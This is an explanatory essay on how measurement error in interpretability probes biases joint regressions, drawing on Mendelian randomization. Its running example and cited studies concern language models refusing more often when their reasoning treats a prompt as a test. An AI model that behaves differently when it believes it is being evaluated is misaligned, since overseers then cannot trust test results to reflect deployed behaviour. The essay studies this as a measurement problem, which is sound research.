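# Measurement error in correlated probe readings, and the bias it causes when a model's behaviour is attributed to several internal features at once

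## Probes, joint attribution and genetic instruments

A language model computes a very large set of numbers between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of these computations, use small classifiers called probes to read properties of the input from the numbers, then ask which properties explain the model's behaviour. The readings contain errors, and when the properties also occur together, as they often do, a statistical analysis that includes several readings at once can attribute an effect to the wrong property. The bias can go in any direction. Genetic epidemiology, which uses inherited differences between people to find the causes of disease, has a developed theory of a problem with the same mathematical form. It is not yet known whether that theory applies to language models.

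### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, usually several thousand numbers long, called the activation and written h. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The activation at a given layer therefore holds the accumulated output of all the layers before it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field).

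A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that researchers take the network to represent, such as a review being hostile or a request being dangerous. Its true value on one input is x. Usage varies widely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and components of circuits among the things called features, and Barez and colleagues require a feature to have a causal effect on behaviour. Here, that requirement would assume the effect that the regression is supposed to find.

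A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers define the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces in the model's activations reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

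A probe is a simple function that someone has trained to read one feature. Usually it is a weighted sum:

x* = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c

The result, x*, is the probe reading. To train a probe, researchers collect labelled texts, run them through the model, and store the activation at a chosen layer and token. Without changing the model, they then fit the weights w and the constant c so that the reading matches the labels as closely as possible. They test the probe on texts not used in training. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), researchers in practice interpret the reading as how strongly that layer represents the concept.

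A recent experiment shows both how well this can work and what it leaves open. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half spoiled by a single change of meaning, and asked whether each one followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time. The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the model's activations, using 29 of the 30 proof structures in their data and testing on the thirtieth, and repeated this for each structure in turn. The probe's AUC was 0.96, which means that it ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96 times in 100. So the activations carried the verdict, and the answers did not vary with it at all. (Most of the trouble turned out to be a badly placed threshold between YES and NO. Correcting that one number raised accuracy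 from 50% to 81%.)

Barez and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows that information is present in a model, but not whether later layers use it. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, also note that probes can sometimes learn randomly assigned labels nearly as well as real ones, in which case the score reflects the probe's capacity to learn. To show that something the model represents also explains its behaviour, researchers need a further step that relates the probe's readings to that behaviour.

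### Why several readings go into one regression

The following example and its numbers are invented. A model refuses some requests and answers others. Feature 1 is "the request is harmful" and feature 2 is "this looks like a test". The two are correlated because people who write safety tests fill them with harmful requests. Refusals in a safety test are a fair guide to ordinary use if feature 1 drives them, but if feature 2 does, the model may comply with the same request in an ordinary setting.

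Let y be a refusal score, such as the log-odds of refusal over many sampled answers, and scale both features to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Suppose that

y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + e

where e covers everything else that affects refusal and has no correlation with either feature. The true effect θ₁ is the change in refusal per unit of harm at a fixed level of test-likeness, and θ₂ is the reverse. Let the correlation between the features be 0.6, and let harm do all the work: θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 0.

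In this example, test-likeness has no effect on refusal (θ₂ = 0 and θ₁ = 0.5). A researcher who regresses refusal on test-likeness alone still gets a slope of θ₂ + 0.6θ₁ = 0.3, entirely because harmful requests tend to accompany test-likeness. The researcher could mistake this slope for evidence that the model grows more cautious when it seems to face a test. A model with θ₂ = 0.3 and θ₁ = 0 would produce the same slope, so the researcher cannot distinguish the two models from the slope alone.

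A joint regression, which relates the behaviour to both features at once, can. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two one-at-a-time slopes, here 0.5 and 0.3, and ρ for the correlation. The joint coefficients are

b₁ = (s₁ − ρs₂) / (1 − ρ²) = (0.5 − 0.18) / 0.64 = 0.5

b₂ = (s₂ − ρs₁) / (1 − ρ²) = (0.3 − 0.30) / 0.64 = 0

The subtraction in the second line removes exactly the part of the slope that came through harm, because the regression used the true values x₁ and x₂. Researchers only have the noisy readings x₁* and x₂*, and with these the subtraction removes the wrong amount.

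The invented case has a fairly close real counterpart. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful prompts and sampled 500 answers to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its written reasoning didn't mention a test, and 79.8% of the time when the reasoning treated the prompt as a test of what it would refuse to do. The researchers call this link correlative, and remarks about testing were more common on some prompts than on others. Weighting every prompt equally shrinks the gap from 45 percentage points to 35, which suggests that part of the gap reflects which prompts lead to such remarks.

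They also ran an experiment in which they took answers whose reasoning did not mention a test, replaced one sentence with a short remark that framed the request as a test of either ability or restraint, and let the model continue. Ten of the eleven remarks shifted compliance in the predicted direction. This is causal evidence about the effect of one framing relative to the other. It remains unclear how much of the model's ordinary refusal comes from harm and how much from suspicion of a test.

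In some models, verbalized evaluation awareness and refusal may not be cleanly separate. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B that distinguish passages mentioning a test from the rest of the reasoning. When they held those neurons at their usual level, the model mentioned tests less often and also refused less often. The loss of these mentions explained only 4 to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from a component of the neurons' output that acts on refusal directly.

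The same team built a probe for the second feature. They gave each of 280 prompts one answer typical of testing and one typical of deployment, then averaged the differences between the paired activations to get a direction. On 120 new prompts, the probe's AUC was 0.81, which is well above chance but far from perfect. Such readings can also contain systematic errors. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that probes of this kind may respond to the layout of benchmark questions, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that rewording the prompts used to build the direction can reverse the apparent relation between a model's size and its score.

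The best measurements of how badly one-at-a-time analysis can mislead come from image models. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) simulated images for which they knew what each model relied on, and scored a pool of concepts, most of which had no effect on the model. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's importance, as measured by linear probes, grew eight- to twelvefold. Measures that scored all the concepts together showed no such growth, but the standard ones had other drawbacks. Partial R², for example, needed about 5,000 images to reach the accuracy that the team's own joint method reached with about 250.

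This is good evidence for joint analysis, but it comes from a setting without measurement error. Rane and colleagues related the network's activations to concept labels that the simulator supplied exactly. Someone who regresses behaviour on probe readings has no exact values to use.

Correlation can also enter the readings when the probes are trained. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026), a study of models that match images to text, points out that a probe will use any signal that helps it predict its label, including a neighbouring concept. Zhou and Gerych instead estimated concept directions by a joint regression on all the labels, which cut the average overlap between directions from 0.171 to 0.111 on an otherwise identical network. But the directions that ignored the other concepts were better at detection, with an AUC of 0.907 against 0.868 for the full method. The probe that detects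 a concept best may therefore be a poor choice for attribution. In the refusal example, a "looks like a test" probe could score well partly by picking up harm.

Joint regressions have been run on language models using measurements other than probe readings. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) relates measured properties of models' written reasoning to the accuracy of their answers, first one property at a time and then all together. In the joint version, the effects typically shrank, and some moved between properties that tend to occur in the same text. This pattern is expected when a joint regression separates overlapping causes correctly, but it can also appear when the regression separates them incorrectly, and the coefficients alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

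### Confounding and instruments

Confounding is the distortion that arises when a third factor affects both a supposed cause and its outcome. In the refusal example, harm confounds the relation between test-likeness and refusal if it is left out of the regression. The joint regression solves this by including harm, but it cannot correct for a factor that nobody has measured. For example, a stilted writing style might both make a request look like a test and make the model more likely to refuse, and no one has trained a probe for that style. Zhou and Gerych acknowledge the same limit in their method, which controls only for the concepts in its dictionary. Collecting more requests makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

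A randomized experiment deals with unmeasured confounders by assigning the cause at random. This is often impossible, since no one can assign people a body weight for forty years. Researchers can instead use an instrument, which is a variable that shifts the supposed cause, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through the causes in the model. *The role of estimation in Mendelian randomization* (Woolf and Burgess, 2025) gives the example of a trial that offers randomly chosen smokers social support for quitting. The smokers who quit may well have been healthier to begin with, but the offer is random. If the people who received it end up healthier as a group, and support improves health only by reducing smoking, then the reduction in smoking must be part of the reason.

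### Mendelian randomization

Mendelian randomization uses inherited genetic variants as instruments. Each parent carries two copies of nearly every gene and passes one on at random, so one child may inherit a variant that slightly raises body mass index while a sibling does not, regardless of their later diet or income. Epidemiologists call the supposed cause, here body mass index, the exposure.

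Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference*, state the three conditions that a variant has to meet:

1. Relevance: the variant is associated with the exposure.
2. Independence: the variant is not associated with unmeasured confounders of the exposure and the outcome.
3. Exclusion: the variant affects the outcome only through the exposure.

Researchers can confirm the first condition with data, but the other two rest largely on biological argument. Independence fails if a variant is more common in a population that also has more of the disease for unrelated reasons. The exclusion condition fails if the variant affects the disease by a second biological route. Geneticists call this horizontal pleiotropy, and Yao and colleagues describe it as widespread.

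With one variant and one exposure the calculation is a single division. Suppose, with invented figures, that carriers of a variant have an average body mass index of 27.5 and non-carriers 27.0, and that their average systolic blood pressures are 130.4 and 130.0. The ratio estimate is

(130.4 − 130.0) / (27.5 − 27.0) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

or 0.8 units of blood pressure for each unit of body mass index. To see why this works, write blood pressure as a constant, plus β times body mass index, plus everything else. By the second and third conditions, "everything else" has the same average among carriers and non-carriers, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is β times the difference in body mass index, and dividing by that difference leaves β. An ordinary regression of blood pressure on body mass index in the same people might give 1.5, because lack of exercise raises both.

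The division assumes that β is the same for everyone, or something close to it. Woolf and Burgess advise against taking the result literally, because it describes a lifelong shift in the exposure that no treatment could reproduce. They prefer to use it as evidence on whether the exposure has an effect.

Now suppose the variant also makes people drink slightly more alcohol, which raises carriers' blood pressure by 0.1. The difference in the numerator becomes 0.5 and the ratio becomes 1.0, so the estimate is a quarter too high. Epidemiologists analyse several exposures together because many variants affect more than one. Once the model includes alcohol, the variant's effect through alcohol no longer violates the method's assumptions.

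To separate the effects of two exposures, body mass index and alcohol intake, on blood pressure, researchers need many genetic variants. They estimate how strongly each variant is associated with each exposure and with blood pressure. They then regress the blood pressure associations on the two sets of exposure associations, with one row of data per variant. All these associations are estimated from finite samples, so they contain error. That error distorts the results most when few variants shift one exposure without also shifting the other.

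### The correspondence

Set beside a joint regression on probe readings, this last regression looks familiar:

| Genetic epidemiology | Language models |
|---|---|
| Exposure (body mass index, alcohol intake) | Feature (harmful, looks like a test) |
| Estimated association of a variant with an exposure | Probe reading on a request |
| Disease or other outcome | Behaviour (refusal) |
| One row of data per variant | One row of data per request |
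| Random inheritance | No obvious counterpart |

In both columns, the analyst wants to estimate the separate effects of correlated causes but has only noisy proxies for them. If bias depends only on the form of the regression and the behaviour of the errors, results from the left column should apply to the right column wherever the errors behave alike. This inference rests on algebra, and no experiment on a language model yet supports it, so the fit of the analogy still has to be examined.

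There are two reasons to be cautious about comparing probe readings with genetic associations. Epidemiologists can usually use the sample size to calculate how much error an estimated association contains, while the error in a probe reading may include part of a neighbouring feature. The last row of the table also has a gap, because people inherit genetic variants at random, whereas the people who write safety tests choose harmful requests deliberately.

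## How noise in one reading changes every coefficient

The joint regression in the refusal example gave harm all the credit because it used the true values. A probe reading is the true value plus an error:

x₁* = x₁ + u₁

x₂* = x₂ + u₂

Suppose the errors are classical, meaning that they are random, average zero, and are unrelated to the true features or to anything else that affects refusal. This is about the least harmful kind of error, yet it can give an inert feature the larger coefficient or reverse a coefficient's sign. Probe errors may well be worse. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), for example, constructs a score that ranks two classes perfectly but still contains a fraction of an unrelated property.

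### The formula

A linear regression depends on the data only through covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Let S be the table of covariances among the true features, with their variances on the diagonal, and let E be the same table for the measurement errors.

1. The errors are unrelated to the true features, so their covariances simply add to those of the features. The readings have covariance S + E.
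2. The errors are also unrelated to the behaviour, so they add nothing to the covariance between readings and behaviour. That stays at Sθ, the value it would have with perfect readings.
3. The regression coefficients are the numbers b that reconcile the two, so that (S + E)b = Sθ.

Solving for b gives

b = (S + E)⁻¹Sθ

With no noise, E is zero and b equals θ. *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors* (Abel, 2018) also writes the result as b = θ − (S + E)⁻¹Eθ, where the second term is the bias. Neither form depends on sample size, so more data reduces the scatter of estimates around b but doesn't move b closer to θ.

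Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, call (S + E)⁻¹S the reliability matrix. It generally has non-zero entries off the diagonal, so noise in one variable can bias the coefficients of all the other variables, including variables measured perfectly.

Behaviour depends on the true features, but the regression contains only noisy readings of them. The formula gives the coefficients we would get by replacing each true feature with the best linear guess at it from all the readings together. If the test-likeness reading helps to guess how harmful a request is, and harmfulness affects behaviour, the reading gets a coefficient even if test-likeness itself has no effect.

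### One feature

With one feature of variance s² and error variance e², the formula reduces to

b = θ × s² / (s² + e²)

The fraction is the reliability of the reading, the share of its variance that comes from the true feature. If the feature has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5, the reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.667, and a true effect of 1 is estimated as 0.667. Some of the variation in the readings is noise, which does not affect refusal, so refusal changes less on average per unit of reading than per unit of harm. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) gives the same expression under its usual name in econometrics, attenuation bias.

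In this case, the coefficient shrinks toward zero and never changes sign, so a researcher who finds an effect despite the noise can treat it as an underestimate. This reasoning does not hold for regressions with several variables, but many people still apply it there. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, reviewed 565 publications in leading medical and epidemiological journals and found that the belief that noise shrinks effects toward zero was still common and that authors almost never supported it with an analysis.

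### Two features, one noisy reading

Let both features have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the errors be independent of each other, with variances e₁ and e₂. Then

b₁ = [(1 + e₂ − ρ²)θ₁ + ρe₂θ₂] / D

b₂ = [(1 + e₁ − ρ²)θ₂ + ρe₁θ₁] / D

where D = (1 + e₁)(1 + e₂) − ρ². Each coefficient mixes a feature's own effect with part of the other feature's effect. The part that test-likeness takes from harm is ρe₁θ₁/D, and it vanishes only if the features are uncorrelated, the harm reading is exact or harm has no effect. Zhu, Burgess and Grant (2022), in *Bias in multivariable Mendelian randomization studies due to measurement error on exposures*, derive an equivalent expression for genetic associations.

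Now change the numbers in the refusal example. Raise the correlation between harm and test-likeness to 0.8, and let harm again do all the work, with θ = (1, 0). The harm probe has error variance 0.5, and the test-likeness probe is perfect. The regression has to satisfy

1.5b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 1

0.8b₁ + b₂ = 0.8

and the solution is b = (0.419, 0.465). Test-likeness has no effect on refusal whatever, and it gets the larger coefficient.

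The harm coefficient falls to 0.419, well below the 0.667 that the probe's reliability would suggest, because test-likeness already accounts for 0.64 of the variance in true harm. Only 0.36 remains for the harm reading to contribute, while the noise variance is still 0.5, and 0.36/(0.36 + 0.5) is 0.419. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) states the general rule that the shrinkage is always at least as severe as the reliability implies, and equally severe only if the noisy variable is uncorrelated with the others. The remaining 0.581 of harm's effect passes to test-likeness at a rate of 0.8, the slope of harm on test-likeness, which adds 0.465 to the test-likeness coefficient.

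The table shows the same model with different amounts of noise in the harm reading.

| Error variance of the harm reading | Reliability | Coefficient on harm | Coefficient on test-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.783 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.419 | 0.465 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.265 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.734 |

As the noise grows, the coefficients approach 0 and 0.8, which is what a regression on test-likeness alone would give. A noisy reading of harm only partly controls for harm, but including it is usually still better than leaving harm out. Kluger, Lobell and Owen (2023) simulated a million regressions in *Biases in Estimates of Air Pollution Impacts*. In about 80% of them, omitting the noisy variables biased the coefficient of an accurately measured variable more than including them did.

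Testing the regression's predictions on new requests would not expose the error. The harm reading alone explains 0.667 of the variance in refusal that true harm explains, and adding test-likeness raises this to 0.791. Test-likeness is inert, but it improves prediction because it helps correct for noise in the harm reading, so a researcher who selected features by predictive accuracy would keep it.

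Measurement error can also reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose test-likeness makes the model a little more compliant, so that θ = (1, −0.3). The coefficient on harm stays at 0.419. The coefficient on test-likeness is its true effect plus the part of harm's effect misattributed to it, −0.3 + 0.465 = 0.165, so a feature that suppresses refusal appears to promote it. With these variances, every true effect of test-likeness between −0.465 and zero comes out positive.

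Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, produced this reversal in simulated data. They set the correlation between two variables at 0.9. The first variable had an effect of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, and the second had a negative effect of varying size and a reliability of 0.95. The formula predicts that the second variable's estimated coefficient will cross zero when its true effect is −0.756. With 500 observations per data set, significant results for that coefficient became rare when the true effect was around −0.76. When the true effect was between that value and zero, significant results became common again, but with the wrong sign.

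They also describe a similar problem in the public debate over Head Start, an American preschool programme. Early analyses controlled for families' socioeconomic status and found that children in the summer version did worse on a test than children who had not attended the programme. Critics objected that the analysts had measured socioeconomic status with error, so controlling for it had not made the groups comparable. Reanalyses that allowed for the error ruled out harm, but whether some of the children had benefited remained in dispute.

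Researchers often record refusal as yes or no and fit a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a refusal. The exact formula no longer applies, but noise in one reading still changes the other coefficients. Brunner and Austin simulated 1,000 logistic regressions with 250 observations each and found a statistically significant effect for a variable with no effect of its own in 957 of them.

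### Noise in both readings

If the test-likeness reading also has an error variance of 0.5, independent of the error in the harm reading, the harm coefficient rises from 0.419 to 0.534 and the test-likeness coefficient falls from 0.465 to 0.248. The attribution improves because a noisier test-likeness reading is a poorer substitute for harm, so less of harm's effect is assigned to it. Similarly, in Brunner and Austin's simulations, false positives became more frequent as the control variable became less reliable, and less frequent as the inert variable became less reliable.

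Klepper, Kamlet and Frank (1993) examined two studies of pollution and health, and found that the conclusions about pollution were more sensitive to measurement error in the study that had measured pollution more accurately. They explained that error in the other variables is the main worry when determining the sign of one coefficient. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether test-likeness matters should worry most about error in the harm probe.

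Abel separates the bias into two parts. When every reading contains noise, all the coefficients shrink by a common factor, here 0.845. Then some of each noisy variable's weight shifts to the variables correlated with it. In this example harm keeps 63% of its weight, so its coefficient is 0.845 × 0.63, or about 0.534. The other 37% moves to test-likeness at the rate of 0.8, which gives 0.845 × 0.37 × 0.8, or about 0.248. If even one reading is exact, the common factor is 1 and all the bias comes from this shift. Because the coefficient on test-likeness rises from 0 to 0.248, Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague's general description of noisy coefficients as attenuated versions of the true ones is too simple.

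A simulation of two air pollutants in *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* gives an idea of how large the shift can be in less stylized conditions. The pollutants were moderately correlated, and the error in fine particles stayed low. As the error in nitrogen dioxide rose from very low to high, the bias in the nitrogen dioxide effect went from +0.7% to −50.0%, and the bias in the particle effect went from −3.7% to +17.8%. The errors were a mixture of types, not purely classical, and the correlation between the pollutants mattered less than it does in the examples here.

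When both readings are equally reliable, the false effect is largest at intermediate reliability. In the refusal example, it peaks at 0.25 when reliability is 0.625 and falls on either side. At low reliability, the test-likeness reading is too noisy to act as a proxy for harm. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found this pattern in false positive rates, which suggested that a moderately reliable control could be worse than a very unreliable one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced the pattern to the assumption that both variables are equally reliable. If the reliability of the tested variable stays fixed, a more reliable control always reduces the false association. Improving only the harm probe therefore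 reduces the false effect, but improving both probes together can increase it at first.

### Errors that move together

So far the errors in the two readings have been independent. Kluger and colleagues point out that predictions from machine-learning models with the same inputs should be expected to have correlated errors, and two probes on the same activation fit that description. Let c be the covariance between the errors. With θ₂ = 0, the false coefficient becomes

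b₂ = (ρe₁ − c)θ₁ / [(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂) − (ρ + c)²]

which is the result that Brunner and Austin derive, written for features with variance 1. The true effects are again (1, 0), the correlation between the features is 0.8, and both error variances are 0.5.

| Error covariance | Correlation between the errors | Coefficient on harm | Coefficient on test-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.534 | 0.248 |
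| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.821 | −0.179 |

The model, the features and the accuracy of each probe are the same in every row. Only the correlation between the probes' errors changes, and this moves the inert feature's coefficient from clearly positive, through zero, to negative.

In the middle row, the errors correlate exactly as strongly as the features do. The part of the test-likeness reading that the harm reading doesn't predict is therefore uncorrelated with true harm, so the inert test-likeness feature correctly has a coefficient of zero. The coefficient on harm is 0.667, the same as in a regression with harm alone. The zero is correct only by coincidence, because errors need not correlate as strongly as features do.

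In the last row both probes make the same error on every request, so the difference between the two readings contains no noise. The regression can therefore cancel some of the noise in the harm reading by giving the test-likeness reading a negative coefficient. A researcher could easily take that coefficient as evidence that the model becomes more compliant when it seems to face a test.

Abel proves that noise can also produce a non-zero coefficient for a feature that has no effect and is uncorrelated with every feature that has one. This can happen when the feature correlates with another feature that has no effect but correlates with a noisily measured cause. Suppose harm and test-likeness have a correlation of 0.6, as do test-likeness and formal writing, while harm and formal writing are uncorrelated. Only harm affects refusal, and only the harm reading is noisy, with error variance 0.5.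 The coefficients are then 0.467 for harm, 0.5 for test-likeness and −0.3 for formal writing. Test-likeness gets a coefficient because it carries information about harm that the noisy reading lacks, and formal writing gets one because it helps remove the part of test-likeness that is unrelated to harm. Checking that a feature is uncorrelated with the suspected cause therefore doesn't rule out a false effect.

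### In what sense the direction is arbitrary

Zhu and colleagues write that the bias can be in any direction. Abel opens with a similar remark from an econometrics textbook, that with several noisy variables "there is very little that can be said". The direction is not random, however, because the formula gives the size and sign of every bias once S, E and θ are known. Researchers usually do not know them. They observe the sum S + E but not how it divides into features and noise.

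In the refusal example, a researcher cannot tell from the data alone whether the harm reading contains error. Suppose that in one model, harm alone drives refusal, with an effect of 1, and the harm reading has error variance 0.5. In another, both readings are exact, the harm feature has variance 1.5, and the true effects are 0.419 for harm and 0.465 for the other feature. Both models imply the same covariances among the readings and between the readings and refusal. If all the variables follow normal distributions and the rest of the variation in refusal is set to match, the models generate data with the same distribution. Testing more requests therefore cannot distinguish them, and the researcher needs outside information about the errors.

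Brakenhoff and colleagues showed that the direction of the bias can depend on which control variable is noisy. They took data on 7,395 patients with vascular disease, treated the recorded values as exact, and added random noise to selected variables. They then re-estimated the relation between systolic blood pressure and later cardiovascular events. The effect of systolic pressure looked smaller when they added noise to diastolic pressure, and larger when they added it to the ankle-brachial index (a comparison of blood pressure at the ankle and the arm).

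The two-feature formula explains the difference, although their survival model was not a linear regression. Noise in a control biases the exposure's coefficient in the direction of ρθ₂, where ρ is the control's correlation with the exposure and θ₂ is the control's own effect. Both controls were negatively associated with cardiovascular events. Diastolic pressure had a correlation of 0.65 with systolic pressure, the exposure, so ρθ₂ was negative, while the ankle-brachial index had a correlation of −0.17, so ρθ₂ was positive.

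In a few situations, a researcher can know the direction without knowing all the quantities:

- With a single feature, the coefficient shrinks toward zero.
- With several uncorrelated readings whose errors are independent, each coefficient shrinks toward zero by its own reliability, as if it were alone in the regression.
- If the only noisy reading is of a feature with no effect, there is no bias in any coefficient. A regression with a noisy test-likeness probe and a perfect harm probe would get the refusal example right.

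The bias is also partly predictable when only one reading is noisy. That reading's coefficient shrinks toward zero regardless of the other features, and only the other coefficients can move away from zero or change sign.

Kluger and colleagues study a broader case, in which each pollutant either reduces crop yields or has no effect on them. They assume that each pair of pollutants is positively correlated with the others held fixed, and that the errors are classical and independent across pollutants. They prove that under these conditions noise can only push the coefficient of an inert pollutant downward, making it look harmful. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to features that either raise refusal or have no effect on it, so an inert feature would appear to raise refusal too. But a researcher would have to know beforehand that no feature lowers refusal, and whether test-likeness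 lowers it is what the researcher is trying to find out.

The guarantee also weakens quickly, to not much better than chance, when the errors can be correlated and non-classical. In their simulations of this case, the bias for an inert pollutant was negative 61% of the time, and 68% of the time when all the pollutants were positively correlated.

### Collinearity and sample size

Strong correlation among the variables in a regression, known as collinearity, makes the coefficient estimates less precise but does not by itself bias them. They are less precise because the regression has few cases in which one feature varies without the other. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of each coefficient is 1.67 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features. Collecting more data still narrows the estimates around the true effects.

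An example from Westfall and Yarkoni separates the effect of noise from the effect of correlation. More people drown in swimming pools on days when more ice cream is sold, because both increase in hot weather. In 120 simulated days, the correlation between the two was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, a false association survived the noisy control 92% of the time. Ice cream sales were equally correlated with temperature in both analyses, so the false result came only from the noise in the control.

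Collinearity makes the bias worse. *Variance as a predictor of health outcomes* (2022) cites a result by the economist Zvi Griliches that correlation between two variables multiplies the bias by 1/(1 − ρ²). For the exact calculation in the refusal example, ρ has to be the correlation between the readings, which is 0.65 because noise in the harm reading lowers it from the 0.8 correlation between the features. The multiplier is then 1.74, so the harm coefficient shrinks by 58%, rather than by the one-third it would lose if harm were the only feature in the regression. The noise also makes the collinearity harder to notice, since a researcher who checks the readings sees a correlation of 0.65 and not 0.8.

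Balancing the data using the noisy measurements does not solve the problem either. Brunner and Austin simulated two correlated yes-or-no variables with classification errors, and the variable with no real effect falsely appeared to have one in 995 of 1,000 data sets. They then discarded observations until all four combinations of the recorded values were equally common, so that the recorded variables were no longer correlated. The false effect still appeared in 919 of 1,000. The equivalent for probes would be to select requests so that all four combinations of high and low readings for harm and test-likeness are equally common. The true features could still be correlated after this selection.

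More data can make the wrong conclusion look more certain, because the confidence interval narrows around a biased estimate. The table gives typical 95% confidence intervals for the coefficient on test-likeness, whose true value is zero, in the earlier case where θ = (1, 0) and only the harm reading is noisy. Everything else that affects refusal is assumed to have variance 1.

| Number of requests | With exact readings | With a noisy harm reading |
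|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.33 to 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.75 |
| 10,000 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.44 to 0.49 |

A larger sample rules out all but tiny effects when the readings are exact, but when the harm reading is noisy, it narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate and eventually excludes the true coefficient. The standard error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size while the bias does not change, so any non-zero bias eventually becomes statistically significant.

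This happens even when the measurements are good. Brunner and Austin gave both variables a reliability of 0.90, which they note would be impressively high in the social sciences, and let the real cause explain half the variance in the outcome. At the highest correlation they tried, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time found an effect of the inert variable in 16% of data sets with 50 observations, 59% with 250 and 99% with 1,000. Running a model on another thousand prompts is easy, so an interpretability study can be large enough to make a small bias of this kind look like a firm result.

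## Weak instruments in Mendelian randomization with several exposures

Collecting more requests did not reduce the bias in the refusal example, because every new request has a reading as noisy as the others. Recruiting more people does reduce the noise in genetic studies' regressions, because most of it comes from estimating associations in a limited number of people. But even large studies can have enough noise left to shift an effect from one exposure to another, and the usual check on instrument quality can miss the problem.

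### The inverse-variance weighted regression

In the earlier example, researchers wanted the separate effects of body mass index and alcohol intake on blood pressure. The standard method has three steps:

1. In one sample of people, they regress each exposure on each genetic variant, one variant at a time. For every variant this gives a slope g₁ for body mass index and a slope g₂ for alcohol.
2. In a separate sample from the same population, they regress blood pressure on each variant. This gives a slope g_Y with a standard error s.
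3. Across the variants, they regress g_Y on g₁ and g₂ without an intercept, giving each variant the weight 1/s². Variants whose association with blood pressure is more precise therefore count for more, and the method takes its name, inverse-variance weighting, from these weights.

Researchers rarely need individual records for this, because genome-wide association studies, which test many variants for association with a trait, publish the slopes and standard errors.

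If a variant affects blood pressure only through the two exposures, its true slopes satisfy g_Y = θ₁g₁ + θ₂g₂. In an invented example, variant A raises body mass index by 0.5, alcohol intake by 0.1 and blood pressure by 0.45, and variant B raises them by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.36. Only one pair of effects fits both variants, θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = 0.5. But if variant B had raised body mass index by 0.4 and alcohol intake by 0.08, in the same ratio as variant A, its equation would have been a multiple of variant A's, and infinitely many pairs would have fitted.

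With individual records from a single sample, researchers can instead use two-stage least squares, regressing each exposure on all the variants and then regressing the outcome on the predicted exposures. Sanderson, Davey Smith and colleagues (2018) point out in *An examination of multivariable Mendelian randomization* that using predicted exposures avoids the bias normally introduced by adjusting for a measured variable that the outcome affects, because the genetically predicted value of that variable does not depend on the outcome.

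An analysis of one exposure, with suitable variants, estimates its total effect, while an analysis of several exposures estimates the direct effect of each with the others held fixed. If body mass index raises blood pressure partly by changing a second exposure in the model, its direct effect excludes that part. The two analyses can therefore give different estimates without either being biased.

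### Where the noise enters

The weighted regression treats g₁ and g₂ as exact. Sampling error in g_Y is noise in the outcome, so it only makes the final estimates less precise. But sampling error in g₁ and g₂ is measurement error in the explanatory variables, so the algebra of the previous section applies, with variants as the rows of data.

The standard error of an exposure slope is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the recorded exposure divided by the square root of the number of people. If a clinic records each person's body mass index with random error, the slope on a variant is still right on average, because the error is unrelated to the person's genes. But the recorded values vary more, so the slope is less precise. Error with the same variance as the exposure reduces precision about as much as losing half the sample.

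Researchers measure instrument strength with the F-statistic, which reflects how well the variants together predict an exposure. With published results, they can approximate it by dividing each variant's slope by its standard error, squaring the ratio and averaging over the variants. Variants with no association would give a value of about 1, so the excess over 1 reflects real association. The reliability of the slopes is therefore about 1 − 1/F, or 0.9 at the conventional minimum F-statistic of 10. With one exposure and two separate samples, a reliability of 0.9 makes the estimated effect about 10% too small.

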